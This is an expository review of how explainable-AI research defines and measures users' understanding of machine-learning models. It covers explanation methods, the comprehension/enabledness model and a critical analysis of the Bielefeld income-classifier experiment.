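# Forms of understanding in explainable AI: intuition, learned understanding and deep enabledness

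## What it means to understand a model, and where the three terms come from

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the part of computer science that develops ways to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to people. The people who receive the explanations, called explainees, can understand a model in more than one way. Some can guess its outputs accurately before they have learned anything about it (intuition). Some learn how it behaves while they can see explanations (learned understanding), and some can still use what they know once the explanations are gone (deep enabledness). The distinction comes from an experiment by a group at Bielefeld University that scored all three, which Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024) reported in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*.

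### A classifier and why its workings are hard to see

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into a fixed set of categories. Developers train it instead of writing its rule by hand. They give a learning algorithm many past cases with the right answer for each, and the algorithm adjusts the classifier until its outputs match those answers well. The Adult dataset, a widely used collection of such cases, holds 15,682 records of individuals in the version used for the Bielefeld experiment. Each record lists a person's attributes, or "features", such as age, occupation, marital status and working hours, and has a label that says whether the person earned more than $50,000 a year. A classifier trained on these records takes a new person's attributes and outputs "over $50,000" or "under $50,000".

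That output is a prediction, which can differ from the person's real income (the "ground truth"). Someone who knows a great deal about incomes may therefore still misjudge what the classifier will output, especially when the classifier is wrong.

The Bielefeld group used a random forest, a classifier that pools the results of many decision trees, each a branching series of questions about the attributes. A patient reader could follow any single tree, but hardly the whole forest. Larger models are even harder to follow. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) points out that the internal state of a modern model can consist of millions of interconnected variables, which are extremely hard to convey to a layperson in a form they can reason with. Even a simple formula becomes unintelligible when it is large enough. *Why Should I Trust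 You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) argues that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to grasp why the model made it, even though every weight is open to inspection. A model can therefore be a "black box" even if the company that owns it doesn't keep it secret.

### Four kinds of explanation

Many explanation methods use only a model's inputs and outputs. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin define explaining a prediction as presenting text or images that show how the parts of a case relate to the model's output. In their example, a model predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can compare that list with her own knowledge.

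Suppose an income classifier predicts that a 38-year-old woman earns less than $50,000. She has never married and has no investment gains or losses. The Bielefeld participants could get four kinds of explanation for cases like hers.

*Feature importance* ranks her attributes by how much each contributed to the output. Her investment outcome may have contributed most, for example, and her age much less. The best-known method is LIME, which Ribeiro and his co-authors introduced in the 2016 paper. LIME makes many altered copies of the case, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. In symbols, it looks for the simple model g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how poorly g approximates the classifier f near the case x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity.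 The weights in g are the explanation, which holds near this woman's case but may fail elsewhere.

A *counterfactual* explanation names a change to the case that would have led to a different output. In an example from Wachter and her co-authors, a lender refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. For the woman, the change might be a different occupation combined with longer hours. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but Wachter and her co-authors add that several different counterfactuals may help more than the smallest one, since people can change some of their attributes and not others.

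An *anchor* is a set of conditions that suffices for a prediction, whatever values the other attributes take. In *Anchors*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) trained a classifier on the Adult data and obtained this one: if a person has no capital gain or loss and has never married, the predicted income is at most $50,000. The conditions suffice in a statistical sense. Among similar cases that meet them, a share of at least τ must get the same output, and *Anchors* sets τ to 0.95. Mindlin and colleagues mistakenly describe anchors as "necessary" conditions. The prediction could not occur without a necessary condition, but the classifier may well put many married people under $50,000 too. Their participants were told that the prediction will stay the same if certain conditions are kept, which matches the word "sufficient" used in *Anchors*.

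A *ceteris paribus* explanation ("other things equal") shows how the output changes when one attribute changes and the rest stay fixed. In the Bielefeld experiment, one answer given to participants was that changing the investment outcome to a major gain, above $5,000, would switch the prediction to over $50,000. A counterfactual explanation works in the opposite direction, starting from the desired output and searching for a change that produces it. According to Christoph Molnar's textbook chapter *Ceteris Paribus Plots*, the method's simplicity means that it cannot show how two attributes act together and can produce cases that hardly exist, such as a winter day at 30 degrees Celsius in a model of bicycle rentals.

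A system can present all of these in one report or supply them on request. *Beyond one-shot explanations* (Mindlin, Beer and colleagues, 2025) reviews systems of the second kind, in which explainees ask questions over several turns of dialogue.

All four explanations concern a single prediction. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls knowledge of the reasons for one decision "local" and knowledge of general patterns "global". An explainee who has only local explanations must generalise from them to understand the classifier, and may do so wrongly. The 2018 paper on anchors gives an example from a model that rates the sentiment of sentences. In a sentence containing "not bad", LIME may show "not" pushing the output towards "positive". A reader who assumes that "not" has the same effect in "not good" will predict the wrong output, although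 the explanation was accurate for the original sentence.

### Understanding the model and understanding the world

The explanations above show why the classifier put the woman under $50,000, but not why she earns what she does. Wachter and her co-authors give the example of a person who finds others more trustworthy if they are Capricorns. His trust may really depend on star sign, but that is no evidence about who deserves trust. Similarly, an anchor that mentions marital status describes the classifier and gives no reason to think that marrying would raise anyone's pay.

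Whether people can understand the world through a model is a separate question from whether they understand the model itself. Beisbart (2025), in *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, starts from neural networks that forecast the weather almost as well as a leading conventional model, although their makers put hardly any meteorology into them. He asks whether such networks help anyone understand why the weather behaves as it does. The philosopher Emily Sullivan has argued that a model need not be simple or transparent to provide this kind of understanding. Beisbart is more doubtful when scientists merely read off a network's predictions, because the network would then have to contain an explanation of the phenomenon, and scientists typically do not know whether it does. He accepts that they can still use networks to find relevant information in a longer investigation. Intuition, learned understanding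 and deep enabledness, however, all come from work on how people understand the model itself.

### Asking people and testing them

Researchers can measure how well an explainee understands a model by asking them, which gives self-reported understanding, or by testing their performance, which gives objective understanding. In *Forms of Understanding of XAI-Explanations*, Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023) make a closely related distinction between how well explainees think they have understood and how well they actually have. They expect the two to differ because people hold misconceptions and are often unaware of what they do not know.

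Researchers usually test understanding by having people simulate the model, and Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of this test. In *forward simulation*, the person sees a case and an explanation and must predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In *counterfactual simulation*, the person sees a case, the model's output and an explanation, and must say what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the second test by showing participants an edited version of the original case and having them predict its output, which is easier to run at scale than having people invent changes. Both variants are now called counterfactual simulation. For the woman in the income example, participants in the older variant would say what must change for the classifier to place her above $50,000,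 while those in the newer one would predict its output if she worked in a different occupation.

In forward simulation, participants can read the answer off many explanations if they have to predict the output for the same case that the explanation covers. LIME's display, for example, includes the predicted probability. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases other than the explained ones. They also measured how well participants predicted the model before seeing any explanation, and they balanced the cases by whether the model was right or wrong, so that nobody could succeed just by guessing the true label.

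Researchers have since applied the tests to language models. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the case is a text with a question about it, and the altered case is the same text with a different question. A predictor guesses the model's answer to the new question, first without and then with the model's explanation of its original answer. The gain in accuracy measures how much the explanation helped. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), which compares human judges with language models as predictors, treats a negative gain as a sign that explanations can mislead.

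Hase and Bansal hold that success at predicting a model's outputs indicates that a person understands why the model produces them. The argument in the 2018 anchors paper is more modest. It is that people who are confident about what a model will do, but are often mistaken, can hardly be said to understand it. This claim is hard to dispute, but it only makes failure count against understanding. Success is weaker evidence, because people can predict well for other reasons. If an income classifier is right most of the time, a person with a fair idea of who earns how much will predict many of its outputs correctly while knowing nothing about the classifier. The Bielefeld experiment included a test before the learning phase to account for this kind of prior knowledge.

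### Where the three terms come from

The three-way distinction began as three scores that Mindlin and colleagues measured at different points in one experiment with lay participants. They measured the first, "intuition", before participants had seen any of the classifier's predictions or any explanations. They measured the second, "understanding over time", during the learning phase, when participants alternated between receiving explanations and answering test questions. This score is meant to capture learned understanding. The third, "model understanding", comes from a final test without explanations.

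Of the three terms, only deep enabledness belongs to an existing theory. According to the paper, the final score "can be seen as a measure of deep enabledness". The paper cites the model of Buschmeier and colleagues, which distinguishes comprehension (knowing that) from enabledness (knowing how), each of which can range from shallow to deep. In that model, deep enabledness is the ability to use what one knows flexibly, in situations the explanation did not cover.

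"Can be seen as" is a cautious phrase, and the paper's argument supports only part of the claim. Mindlin and colleagues define objective understanding as functional understanding, which lets a person operate a system, as opposed to insight into its inner workings. They liken functional understanding to enabledness and note that it is generally easier to measure than deep structural knowledge. This is a reason to call the final score a measure of enabledness, but it does not show that the enabledness is deep. In the 2025 version of their article, Buschmeier and colleagues cite the experiment as measuring "users' enabledness to predict income", without the word "deep".

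Intuition and learned understanding, as the experiment scores them, are therefore defined by when the test happened, while deep enabledness is a kind of knowledge. The timing of a test does not show who has that knowledge. A quick participant might reach it halfway through the learning phase, and another might do well in the final test without it, by remembering a few rules of thumb that would fail on unfamiliar cases. The researchers also computed the first score against people's real incomes rather than the classifier's outputs, so it mainly measures knowledge of incomes, not of the model. A rise from the first score to the last therefore does not prove that the same understanding has deepened, and each of the three terms needs separate examination.

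## Comprehension and enabledness, each shallow or deep

Deep enabledness is one part of a larger model of what people gain from a successful explanation. Buschmeier and colleagues, twenty researchers from fields including linguistics, psychology, sociology and computer science, meant the model to cover everyday explanations of any kind, whether of a board game, a grammar rule, a piece of code or the output of an AI system.

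The model includes two kinds of gain, *comprehension* and *enabledness*. Comprehension (knowing that) covers facts, concepts and reasons that a person can put into words. At its best, it is a conceptual framework that extends beyond what the person can directly perceive. Enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something) can be shallow, as in starting an internet search, or deep, as in programming a computer game.

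The two terms are older than the model. INF Wiki's *Understanding*, which quotes the funding proposal of the group's research centre, describes "enabling" and "comprehension" as practices of explaining. Enabling someone meant explaining something to help them choose or perform an action, while comprehension involved "reflexive awareness". In the later model, the terms describe the understanding the explainee ends up with.

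Comprehension and enabledness can each be shallow or deep, which gives four fields. One of the group's running examples is the English present progressive ("I am reading"), which is hard for speakers of languages without such a form.

| | Shallow enabledness | Deep enabledness |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow comprehension | A beginner who can form "I am reading" with a few verbs from class but does not know when to use it | A native speaker who picks the right form but cannot say why |
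| Deep comprehension | A learner who knows the rules and the reasons but cannot produce correct sentences spontaneously in conversation | A scholar who uses the form correctly, can justify it, and can think up new contexts for it |

Buschmeier and colleagues use four categories only for simplicity. They regard depth as continuous and do not treat comprehension and enabledness as independent.

### What the model owes to research on learning

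The two kinds of gain come from educational psychology. De Jong and Ferguson-Hessler (1996), in *Types and qualities of knowledge*, arranged knowledge in a matrix of types and qualities. Buschmeier and colleagues adopted two of the types, renaming conceptual knowledge (facts, concepts and principles) comprehension and procedural knowledge (actions that turn one state of affairs into another) enabledness. They chose the new names to tie the terms to explanation, where success depends partly on the explainee's own goals.

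The distinction between shallow and deep comes from a quality that de Jong and Ferguson-Hessler called level. Shallow conceptual knowledge consists of symbols and formulas, while deep conceptual knowledge consists of concepts and the relations between them. Procedural knowledge ranges from rules and recipes, which are shallow, to meaningful actions, which are deep.

The matrix has four more qualities. Structure concerns whether the pieces of someone's knowledge are isolated or organised, as they are in an expert's mind. Generality concerns how wide a domain the knowledge covers, and a person can be an expert in one domain and a novice in another. Modality is the form the knowledge takes, such as words or pictures, and Buschmeier and colleagues add the body as another form. Automation occurs when practice fuses many steps into one routine. A learner driver is told each step in words but years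 later performs them all without thinking, and may then find them hard to describe. Automation therefore helps explain why people can do things they cannot fully put into words.

The other source is Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of what teachers want students to learn. Krathwohl (2002), in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*, writes that Benjamin Bloom's group began meeting in 1949 so that universities could share examination questions. The group's 1956 version had six categories, which they assumed students had to master in order: Knowledge, Comprehension, Application, Analysis, Synthesis and Evaluation. The 2001 revision separated the kind of knowledge (factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive) from what a student does with it (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate or create).

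Buschmeier and colleagues use both halves of the revision. They assign factual and conceptual knowledge to comprehension and procedural knowledge to enabledness, and leave out metacognitive knowledge, which is knowledge about thinking. They treat the progression from remembering to creating as a progression from shallow to deep.

That last step is weaker than the rest. The revisers gave up the strict hierarchy because, as Krathwohl notes, explaining something can be more complex than executing a known procedure. Buschmeier and colleagues themselves point out that "creating" might mean producing a new sentence or a scientific article. "Comprehension" also changes meaning. In 1956 it named the second-lowest of six categories, but in the four-field model it covers everything from a single fact to a theory. The revisers renamed the category "Understand", a word the original group had considered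 and dropped. That group had found that teachers who want students to "really" understand may mean anything from Comprehension to Synthesis.

### The "99 bottles" loop

The main worked example is a short program that prints a counting song in which one bottle falls in every verse. It uses a while-loop, an instruction to repeat some lines of code for as long as a condition holds. Reduced to its skeleton, the program looks like this:

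```
counter ← 99
while counter > 0:
    print the opening lines, using counter
    counter ← counter − 1
    print the last line, using counter
```

A person with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song, that the indented lines repeat, and that "counter > 0" is the condition for repeating them. They can point to the first line of the code to explain why the song starts at 99. Someone with deep comprehension sees that the loop keeps changing the number its condition checks, which is why it eventually stops. They may also notice that the program wrongly prints "1 bottles" when the counter reaches one. They realise that a while-loop has quite different uses, such as retrying a download over a bad connection until the whole file has arrived.

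With shallow enabledness, a person can make the song start at 77, stop early or lose two bottles in each verse. Deep enabledness would let them fix the "1 bottles" flaw. Buschmeier and colleagues imagine them doing this by rearranging lines and combining several loops.

These assignments are open to question. Suppose a learner makes the song lose two bottles per verse by changing the 1 in the subtraction to a 2. The counter runs 99, 97, 95 and so on down to 1. Since 1 is still greater than 0, the loop runs again, and the song ends with "−1 bottles". Foreseeing this requires understanding how the subtraction and the condition interact, which is deep comprehension under the model. The edit is shallow only if the result doesn't have to be right. The supposedly deep repair can be simple, because a programmer can stop the loop while two bottles remain, which is a shallow edit, and type out the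 last two verses by hand.

### Skill without reasons, and reasons without skill

The two mixed fields show best why the group wanted two dimensions, because one person can be far ahead on one of them. For deep enabledness with shallow comprehension, the example is an experienced programmer who is self-taught and has no formal training in logic or algorithms. This programmer writes the loop's stopping condition correctly out of experience and habit but cannot justify it. (The preprint has "can easily motivate" at this point, evidently a slip for "cannot", since the example illustrates shallow comprehension.)

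Outside help can produce a weaker version of the same profile. A user with no programming skills may be able to run a script by putting ready-made commands in the right place, and may even repeat this in a slightly different setting. Their enabledness grows without them understanding the programming language any better.

Buschmeier and colleagues expect few people to combine deep enabledness with shallow comprehension, because they hold that deep enabledness requires some comprehension. They limit this claim to complex actions that people perform after an explanation. It therefore does not cover the many native speakers who use their grammar perfectly but cannot explain it, since they did not learn it from explanations.

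Teachers know the opposite profile, deep comprehension with shallow enabledness, as *inert knowledge*. The term goes back to the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead, who wrote of inert ideas in 1929. In one of the group's examples, a person knows a great deal about spinning yarn by hand, including the types of wheel, the properties of fibres and the principle of twist. But the person does not know how much twist the yarn needs, how fast to draw out the fibre or how to correct a mistake. In the programming example, a person fully grasps the loop's stopping criterion but cannot formulate it recursively, that is, as a procedure that calls itself.

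Psychologists have explained inert knowledge in several ways. People may be able to use what they know but lack the motivation, see no benefit in using it, or fail to notice that it is relevant. For example, a student may know plenty about learning strategies but not recognise that a problem at school concerns them. The knowledge may also have the wrong form, because the person has never practised it into a routine or never learned when it applies. Theorists of "situated cognition" hold that knowledge is tied to the situations in which people acquire it, so they expect it not to carry over to other situations and do not see this as a defect.

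The choice between these explanations affects what a test result means. An explainee who could predict a classifier's output but makes no effort will score as badly as one who never learned how. In the model, both fall in the field of shallow enabledness, although only the first can do the task.

### The loan client and agency

Buschmeier and colleagues use an imaginary bank client to show that the model also fits existing XAI methods. The client knows how to read counterfactual explanations but does not know how banks decide on loans, and so starts with shallow comprehension and shallow enabledness. The bank's website asks for personal details, income and credit score, and for the amount, term, interest rate and purpose of the loan. Just filling in the form teaches the client a little, since the decision probably depends on these items.

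The system rejects the loan request. The client then asks contrastive questions (why one outcome occurred instead of another) about income, amount, term and purpose. The answers deepen the client's comprehension. For instance, the client may learn that the inputs are not independent, and that small changes to several of them may achieve more than a large change to one. As the client keeps experimenting, enabledness grows too. The client gets better at predicting the decision for altered inputs, and can work out which loans they could get and which personal circumstances would have to change to get the original one.

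All this depends on two prerequisites. The client must know how to interpret the kind of explanation the system offers, including how to ask a contrastive question. A person who learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan, and takes that to be the bank's general threshold, has misinterpreted the explanation. The client must also know how to use such explanations systematically to make sense of the system's outputs, rather than trying changes at random. The group observes that systems of this kind leave the whole responsibility for understanding with the client, and would prefer systems that monitor the explainee and adapt. Their example is an illustration, not an experiment, and it describes a well-prepared user because it assumes from the start that the client can interpret counterfactuals.

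By the end of the story, the client has *agency*, which in this model results only from deep comprehension and deep enabledness together. Buschmeier and colleagues describe it as the ability to control and adapt one's digital environment. A programmer with agency understands the theory of stopping criteria and can apply it in whatever programming language the job requires.

It is unclear how much comprehension and enabledness agency requires. Buschmeier and colleagues mostly call deep understanding of both kinds a prerequisite for agency, but in one passage they say a "mid to high degree" of both suffices, and in another that a high degree of both "is agency". In their closing discussion, they add healthy distrust of AI, awareness of its biases, and the power to overcome discrimination. Treating deep understanding as a prerequisite is the most plausible reading, because a client may know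 that a higher income would change the bank's decision, and predict the new decision perfectly, but have no means of earning more.

### How to tell which field a person is in

Buschmeier and colleagues recommend measuring people's prior knowledge at the start of an explanation, and they describe three questionnaires from earlier research. In the first, people answer true-or-false questions about the concepts of the domain. In the other two, they report how well they know the domain and how often they have dealt with it. Researchers can also have people think aloud, solve problems or predict what a system will do. Asking only about the domain is simplest, but it misses most of the knowledge people bring to the explanation.

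Researchers can test shallow comprehension by asking for a summary. The proposed test for enabledness varies the task and lets people use outside resources. Success suggests shallow or intermediate enabledness if the resources closely resemble those present during the explanation, and deeper enabledness if the researcher has altered them so that people must apply what they know to new cases in the same domain. Speed and error rates show how far a skill has become automatic.

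Researchers can find people like the self-taught programmer by combining a task with a questionnaire. Someone who completes the task but cannot say how or why probably has shallow comprehension. This inference can be wrong, because a person who cannot explain may be on the way to comprehension. Susan Goldin-Meadow and her colleagues found that some learners who could neither solve a mathematical problem nor explain their attempt made gestures that contained relevant information about the solution. These learners were also more likely to benefit from further explanation.

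Buschmeier and colleagues give no separate test for inert knowledge, but the same two measures could detect it, since a person with inert knowledge would give a good explanation but fail the task. They don't accept recall of facts as evidence that someone has both deep comprehension and deep enabledness. They follow the education researcher David Perkins, who holds that people show understanding when they "think and act flexibly around what they know". Researchers therefore have to put people in an unfamiliar situation and see whether they find a solution.

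### Deep by what standard?

None of these tests sets a threshold between shallow and deep understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues acknowledge that there is "no static definition of deep understanding" and that depth is likely to change when the goal or domain does. A client's knowledge of a bank's system may be deep enough for deciding whether to ask for a smaller loan but too shallow for finding out whether the system discriminates against women. Researchers can therefore compare the depth of two people's understanding only after fixing a goal and a domain, and "deep" scores from different experiments do not necessarily mean the same thing.

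Researchers who study learning have long faced this difficulty. Lawson and Askell-Williams (2012), in *Framing the features of good quality knowledge for teachers and students*, trace much of the popularity of "deep" to a 1972 theory of memory, which held that the more deeply people analyse something, the longer they retain it. Later researchers interpreted depth as elaboration, distinctiveness or strength, and also applied the word to students' study habits. Lawson and Askell-Williams conclude that a single term cannot describe good knowledge and propose six dimensions: extent, well-foundedness, structure, complexity, generativity and variety of format.

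The four-field model most needs a criterion of well-foundedness. Buschmeier and colleagues concede that an explanation can produce "a false structure at a very deep level", so an explainee could have an elaborate, well-connected picture of a classifier that is wrong. The definition of deep comprehension does not exclude such a person, so a detailed account of how the classifier works does not prove that the account is correct.

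### Knowledge and understanding

Buschmeier and colleagues define both kinds of understanding as kinds of knowing, which takes a side in a philosophical dispute. Many philosophers hold that a person can know isolated facts, and acquire them easily, but understands only after connecting them into a structured whole. Others, such as Kareem Khalifa, see little difference between understanding something and knowing a good explanation of it. Buschmeier and colleagues call the differences "marginal at best" and set the debate aside. They also assume, for convenience, that explanations can transfer knowledge and so produce understanding.

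This weakens the model less than one might expect, because its measure of depth still captures the idea of a connected whole. Deep comprehension consists of many concepts with many links between them, while shallow comprehension has few of either. A philosopher who distinguishes knowledge from understanding could keep the model and say that only deep comprehension counts as understanding. The loan client who has learned only that income matters would then know something about the system without understanding it.

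A harder problem is that Buschmeier and colleagues use "knowledge" more loosely than philosophers, who usually hold that nobody can know what is false. Their example of socially shared "knowledge", in quotation marks, is the belief that the sun and planets circle the earth. They want to allow for the personal side of knowledge, since two people who read the same book learn different things from it. However, there is a fact about what a classifier does, and an explainee who is wrong about it has misunderstood the classifier rather than understood it differently.

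### Can anyone observe comprehension by itself?

People show comprehension only through what they do, such as summarising, answering, choosing or explaining, and each of these is an ability. Buschmeier and colleagues admit that this makes it difficult to separate comprehension cleanly from enabledness. Their definitions are also in tension. They say that comprehension is "always" explicit knowledge, but elsewhere they say that people with shallow comprehension may be unable to put what they know into words.

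Research on school mathematics shows that conceptual and procedural knowledge can be measured separately, though this is hard. In *Discriminant validity and interrelations of conceptual and procedural knowledge*, D'Erchie, Forsmann and colleagues (2026) tested 571 German students on fractions and algebra. Students answered conceptual questions, such as how many fractions lie between 3/8 and 7/8, and procedural ones, such as calculating 10/11 − 9/10. A statistical model that treated the two kinds of knowledge as distinct in each topic fitted the answers better than simpler models did, but the two were highly correlated within each topic. D'Erchie and colleagues also describe conceptual knowledge as flexible and transferable to new problems, and procedural knowledge as closer to routine. In the four-field model, however, flexible use in new situations is the mark of deep enabledness, so success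 on an unfamiliar problem could count as "knowing that" in one tradition and "knowing how" in the other.

A direct test of the group's own distinction gives weaker support. In *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), trained students explained the board game Quarto! to 104 people who did not know it. Some explanations concentrated on the pieces and rules, some on strategy and purpose, and some connected the two. The participants then judged 25 statements about the game, which measured comprehension, and solved six game situations, which measured enabledness. Those who had heard the connected explanations did better on enabledness than the other two groups combined (p = .030), but no better on comprehension.

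The two scores should have moved together if they measured the same thing, so the result is evidence for two dimensions, but weak evidence. The six enabledness questions had a reliability of .49 and the comprehension questions .65, while researchers commonly want at least .7. Many participants scored near the maximum, which could have hidden a real difference in comprehension. When Terfloth and colleagues compared all three groups separately, the difference in enabledness was not statistically significant (p = .087).

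This uncertainty also affects the standard tests in XAI. In the while-loop example, Buschmeier and colleagues count it as a sign of deeper comprehension if a person can say what the program would print after a change to the code. In the loan example, they count it as enabledness if the client can predict the decision after a change to the inputs. Both are forms of counterfactual simulation. A correct prediction alone does not show whether the person reasoned from an account of the system they could put into words or relied on a practised feel for it. To find out, a researcher would also have to ask the person for their reasons.

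## How one experiment measured the three forms

Mindlin and colleagues presented the Bielefeld experiment at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Santiago de Compostela in October 2024. Participants read a description of a person and chose between "over $50,000" and "under $50,000". All three scores come from these predictions alone. In the final test, participants also gave reasons for their choices, but the researchers used these only to filter out people who had not paid attention.

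Mindlin and colleagues used the scores to test whether lay people understand a classifier better when they choose their own questions than when they receive every explanation at once in a written report. Several groups had already built systems that explain a model in dialogue, but had mostly evaluated them by asking users for their opinions. Earlier studies of interactive explanations also had mixed results. Mindlin and colleagues cite one in which interaction improved objective understanding but took more time and reduced satisfaction, and another in which explanations adapted to the listener did not consistently work better than fixed ones.

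### What a pre-study with students changed

The researchers first tried their design on 80 bachelor students of computer science, using diabetes patients' medical records. The students struggled with the medical names of the attributes, and some looked them up online or guessed. All the attributes were numbers, and the thresholds that mattered varied from case to case, so students found it hard to remember what they had learned and apply it to the next patient. The researchers had also picked the test cases at random, and many differed so much from the explained cases that the explanations helped little.

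For the main study, the researchers switched to the Adult income data, whose attributes are mostly familiar categories such as occupation and marital status. They also replaced the random test cases with slightly altered versions of the cases that had been explained.

This second change made sense for comparing two ways of presenting explanations, since a test that almost everyone fails cannot reveal a difference between them. However, it limits what the study can show about deep enabledness. In the four-field model, a deeply enabled person can use an explanation on clearly different cases. The students had found this very difficult, and participants in the main study were given a less demanding task.

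### The classifier and the participants

The random forest used only some of the attributes in the Adult data and reached an area under the curve of 0.9 on records it had not seen in training. Given one random person who earns over $50,000 and one who does not, it will rate the first as more likely to earn over that amount about 90% of the time. This makes it a good classifier, though it still gets some people wrong.

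Mindlin and colleagues added an invented attribute, "Work Life Balance", with random values. It had no influence on the output, and the explanations always presented it as the least important attribute.

The researchers recruited 200 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. The published paper dates recruitment to April 2024, the preprint to April 2023. All participants were native English speakers living in the United Kingdom or the United States. They typically took 26 minutes and earned an average of £10.57 an hour, with a bonus for the top 10% of scorers on the final test.

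The analysis covers only 107 of the participants, 54 who read reports (the static group) and 53 who chose questions (the question group). They were 19 to 70 years old, with an average age of about 41, and 97 rated their knowledge of machine-learning applications as moderate or lower. Mindlin and colleagues therefore limit their conclusions to lay users.

The analysis excluded the other 93 people, nearly half of those recruited. Some had not finished or had failed every check that they were reading the instructions. Others had been suspiciously fast or had cited Work Life Balance to justify their final answers. Mindlin and colleagues name hurried participants as a limitation of online studies and present the exclusions as their remedy.

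Excluding people based on Work Life Balance is a problem because it depends on what they did in the final test. Anyone who relied on that attribute had missed something the explanations conveyed, so the rule removes some of the participants who understood the classifier least. It may also have affected the two groups differently. Every report in the static group listed Work Life Balance as the least important attribute, while the question group learned this only if they asked a question that revealed it. The two groups ended up almost equal in size, which is reassuring, but Mindlin and colleagues do not break the exclusions down by rule or by group.

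### Forty predictions in three phases

Each participant made forty predictions. The first ten were the initial test, which measured intuition. These ten cases were people from the dataset, half with high incomes and half with low incomes.

The learning phase had ten rounds, each with a teaching step and a testing step. In the teaching step, participants saw a case and made a prediction before seeing the classifier's output and the explanations. Psychologists call such a delay "cognitive forcing" because it makes people think for themselves before they get help.

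The static group then read a report containing all the explanations. The question group picked questions from a list, and the answers appeared in a chat window. Three of the seven questions were about which attributes mattered most, which mattered least, and how strong each one was, and these were answered using LIME. Counterfactuals, anchors and *ceteris paribus* explanations answered one question each. The last question was about the data itself, for instance how age is distributed (from 17 to 90, with a mean of about 38).

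Participants could ask only fixed questions. Mindlin and colleagues chose this design because a system that interprets free text can misunderstand it, and because adapting an existing one to new data would have meant processing around 40,000 phrases. They acknowledge that people ask far more varied questions in real conversations, and regard their system as a baseline.

In the testing step, participants predicted the classifier's output for an altered version of the case they had just studied, with the changes highlighted. These predictions provided the score for understanding over time. The correct answer could only be the classifier's output, because the people in the altered cases do not exist and have no real income.

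The researchers created closely related cases by randomly changing one to three attributes each time. For example, if one of the ten people in the initial test was a married clerk of 45 with no investment gains, the teaching case might be the same man in a specialised occupation, and the testing case might also give him a large investment gain.

The difficulty of this task depends on how often a change altered the classifier's output, and the paper gives two descriptions of this that are hard to reconcile. In the first, the testing case would probably stay in the same "decision region" as the teaching case, so the classifier would treat both alike. In the second, the researchers balanced changes that altered the prediction against changes that did not. A participant who always repeated the classifier's previous answer would do very well under the first description but get only about half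 the cases right under the second.

After the ten rounds, participants rated their own understanding, stated which questions they preferred, and learned how many testing cases they had got right. In the final test, they had to predict how the classifier would judge the ten people from the initial test, without seeing its outputs or any explanations. These predictions gave the score for model understanding.

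### From right answers to scores

Some cases are harder than others, and the researchers could not tell in advance which ones. They therefore did not simply count right answers but used a one-parameter model from item response theory, a branch of statistics for analysing tests. The model, also known as the Rasch model, gives each participant an ability and each case a difficulty, and relates the two as follows:

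P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

A participant with an ability of 1 has a chance of 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of getting a case with a difficulty of 0 right. On a case with a difficulty of 2, the same person's chance falls to 27%. When ability and difficulty are equal, the chance is 50%. A tutorial by Schulze, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), *Using Item Response Theory Models in Scaling Severity Scores in Alcohol Research*, gives a rule of thumb of at least ten respondents per question. The experiment just meets it, with 107 people and ten cases.

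Simply counting right answers would have led to almost the same result as using the Rasch model. *Recognize the Value of the Sum Score, Psychometrics’ Greatest Accomplishment* points out that the model's estimate of a person's ability depends on how many questions they got right, not on which ones. All participants judged the same ten cases, so someone with seven right answers should get the same score whichever seven they were, and a higher score than someone with six. Mindlin and colleagues compared the groups with a test that considers only the order of the scores.

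The scores varied somewhat between runs of the estimation, and the researchers averaged them over 100 runs. Only eleven totals were possible, so many participants must have tied, and the variation between runs probably determined how those participants were ranked.

The formula also fits a two-answer test rather poorly. Under the formula, the chance of success approaches zero for people of very low ability, but anyone can expect to get half the cases right by tossing a coin. With ten cases, a person who guesses every time will get seven or more right about 17% of the time. Researchers can therefore learn little about any one participant from the score, though such luck largely evens out when they compare groups of more than fifty.

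### What the groups scored

The groups did not differ significantly in intuition, but the question group finished with a higher score for model understanding.

| Measure | Right answer | Difference between the groups |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition | The person's real income bracket | Not significant (U = 1387, p = 0.39) |
| Understanding over time | The classifier's output | Not significant |
| Model understanding | The classifier's output | Higher in the question group (U = 998, p = 0.004) |
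| Self-reported understanding | None | Not significant |
| Confidence in the final predictions | None | Not significant |

The Mann–Whitney statistic, U, is a count of how often a member of one group scores higher than a member of the other, across all possible pairs, with ties counting as half. Here there are 54 × 53 = 2,862 pairs. The count is 998 for the static group and 1,864 for the question group. A randomly chosen member of the question group therefore has about a 65% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen member of the static group, compared with 50% if the form of presentation made no difference. A standard approximation gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 55% to 75%. The effect is moderate, and many people who read reports did better than many who chose questions. In intuition the split was 48% to 52%, so the groups started out almost equal.

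The reported p-values match one-sided tests, which look for a difference in only one direction. The two-sided values would be about 0.78 for intuition and 0.007 for model understanding. A one-sided test is defensible for the final score if the researchers had predicted before the experiment that questions would help. It makes little sense for intuition, because either group could have started ahead by chance. The main result is significant with either test, even after a strict correction for testing four outcomes after the explanations, which lowers the usual threshold from 0.05 to 0.0125.

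It is harder to interpret why the two groups did not differ in understanding over time. The benefit of choosing questions may build up slowly, or the test cases may have been so similar to the explained ones that both groups handled them equally well.

The experiment also had no group without explanations. It shows that one way of presenting them led to better predictions than another, but not how much either group learned from them.

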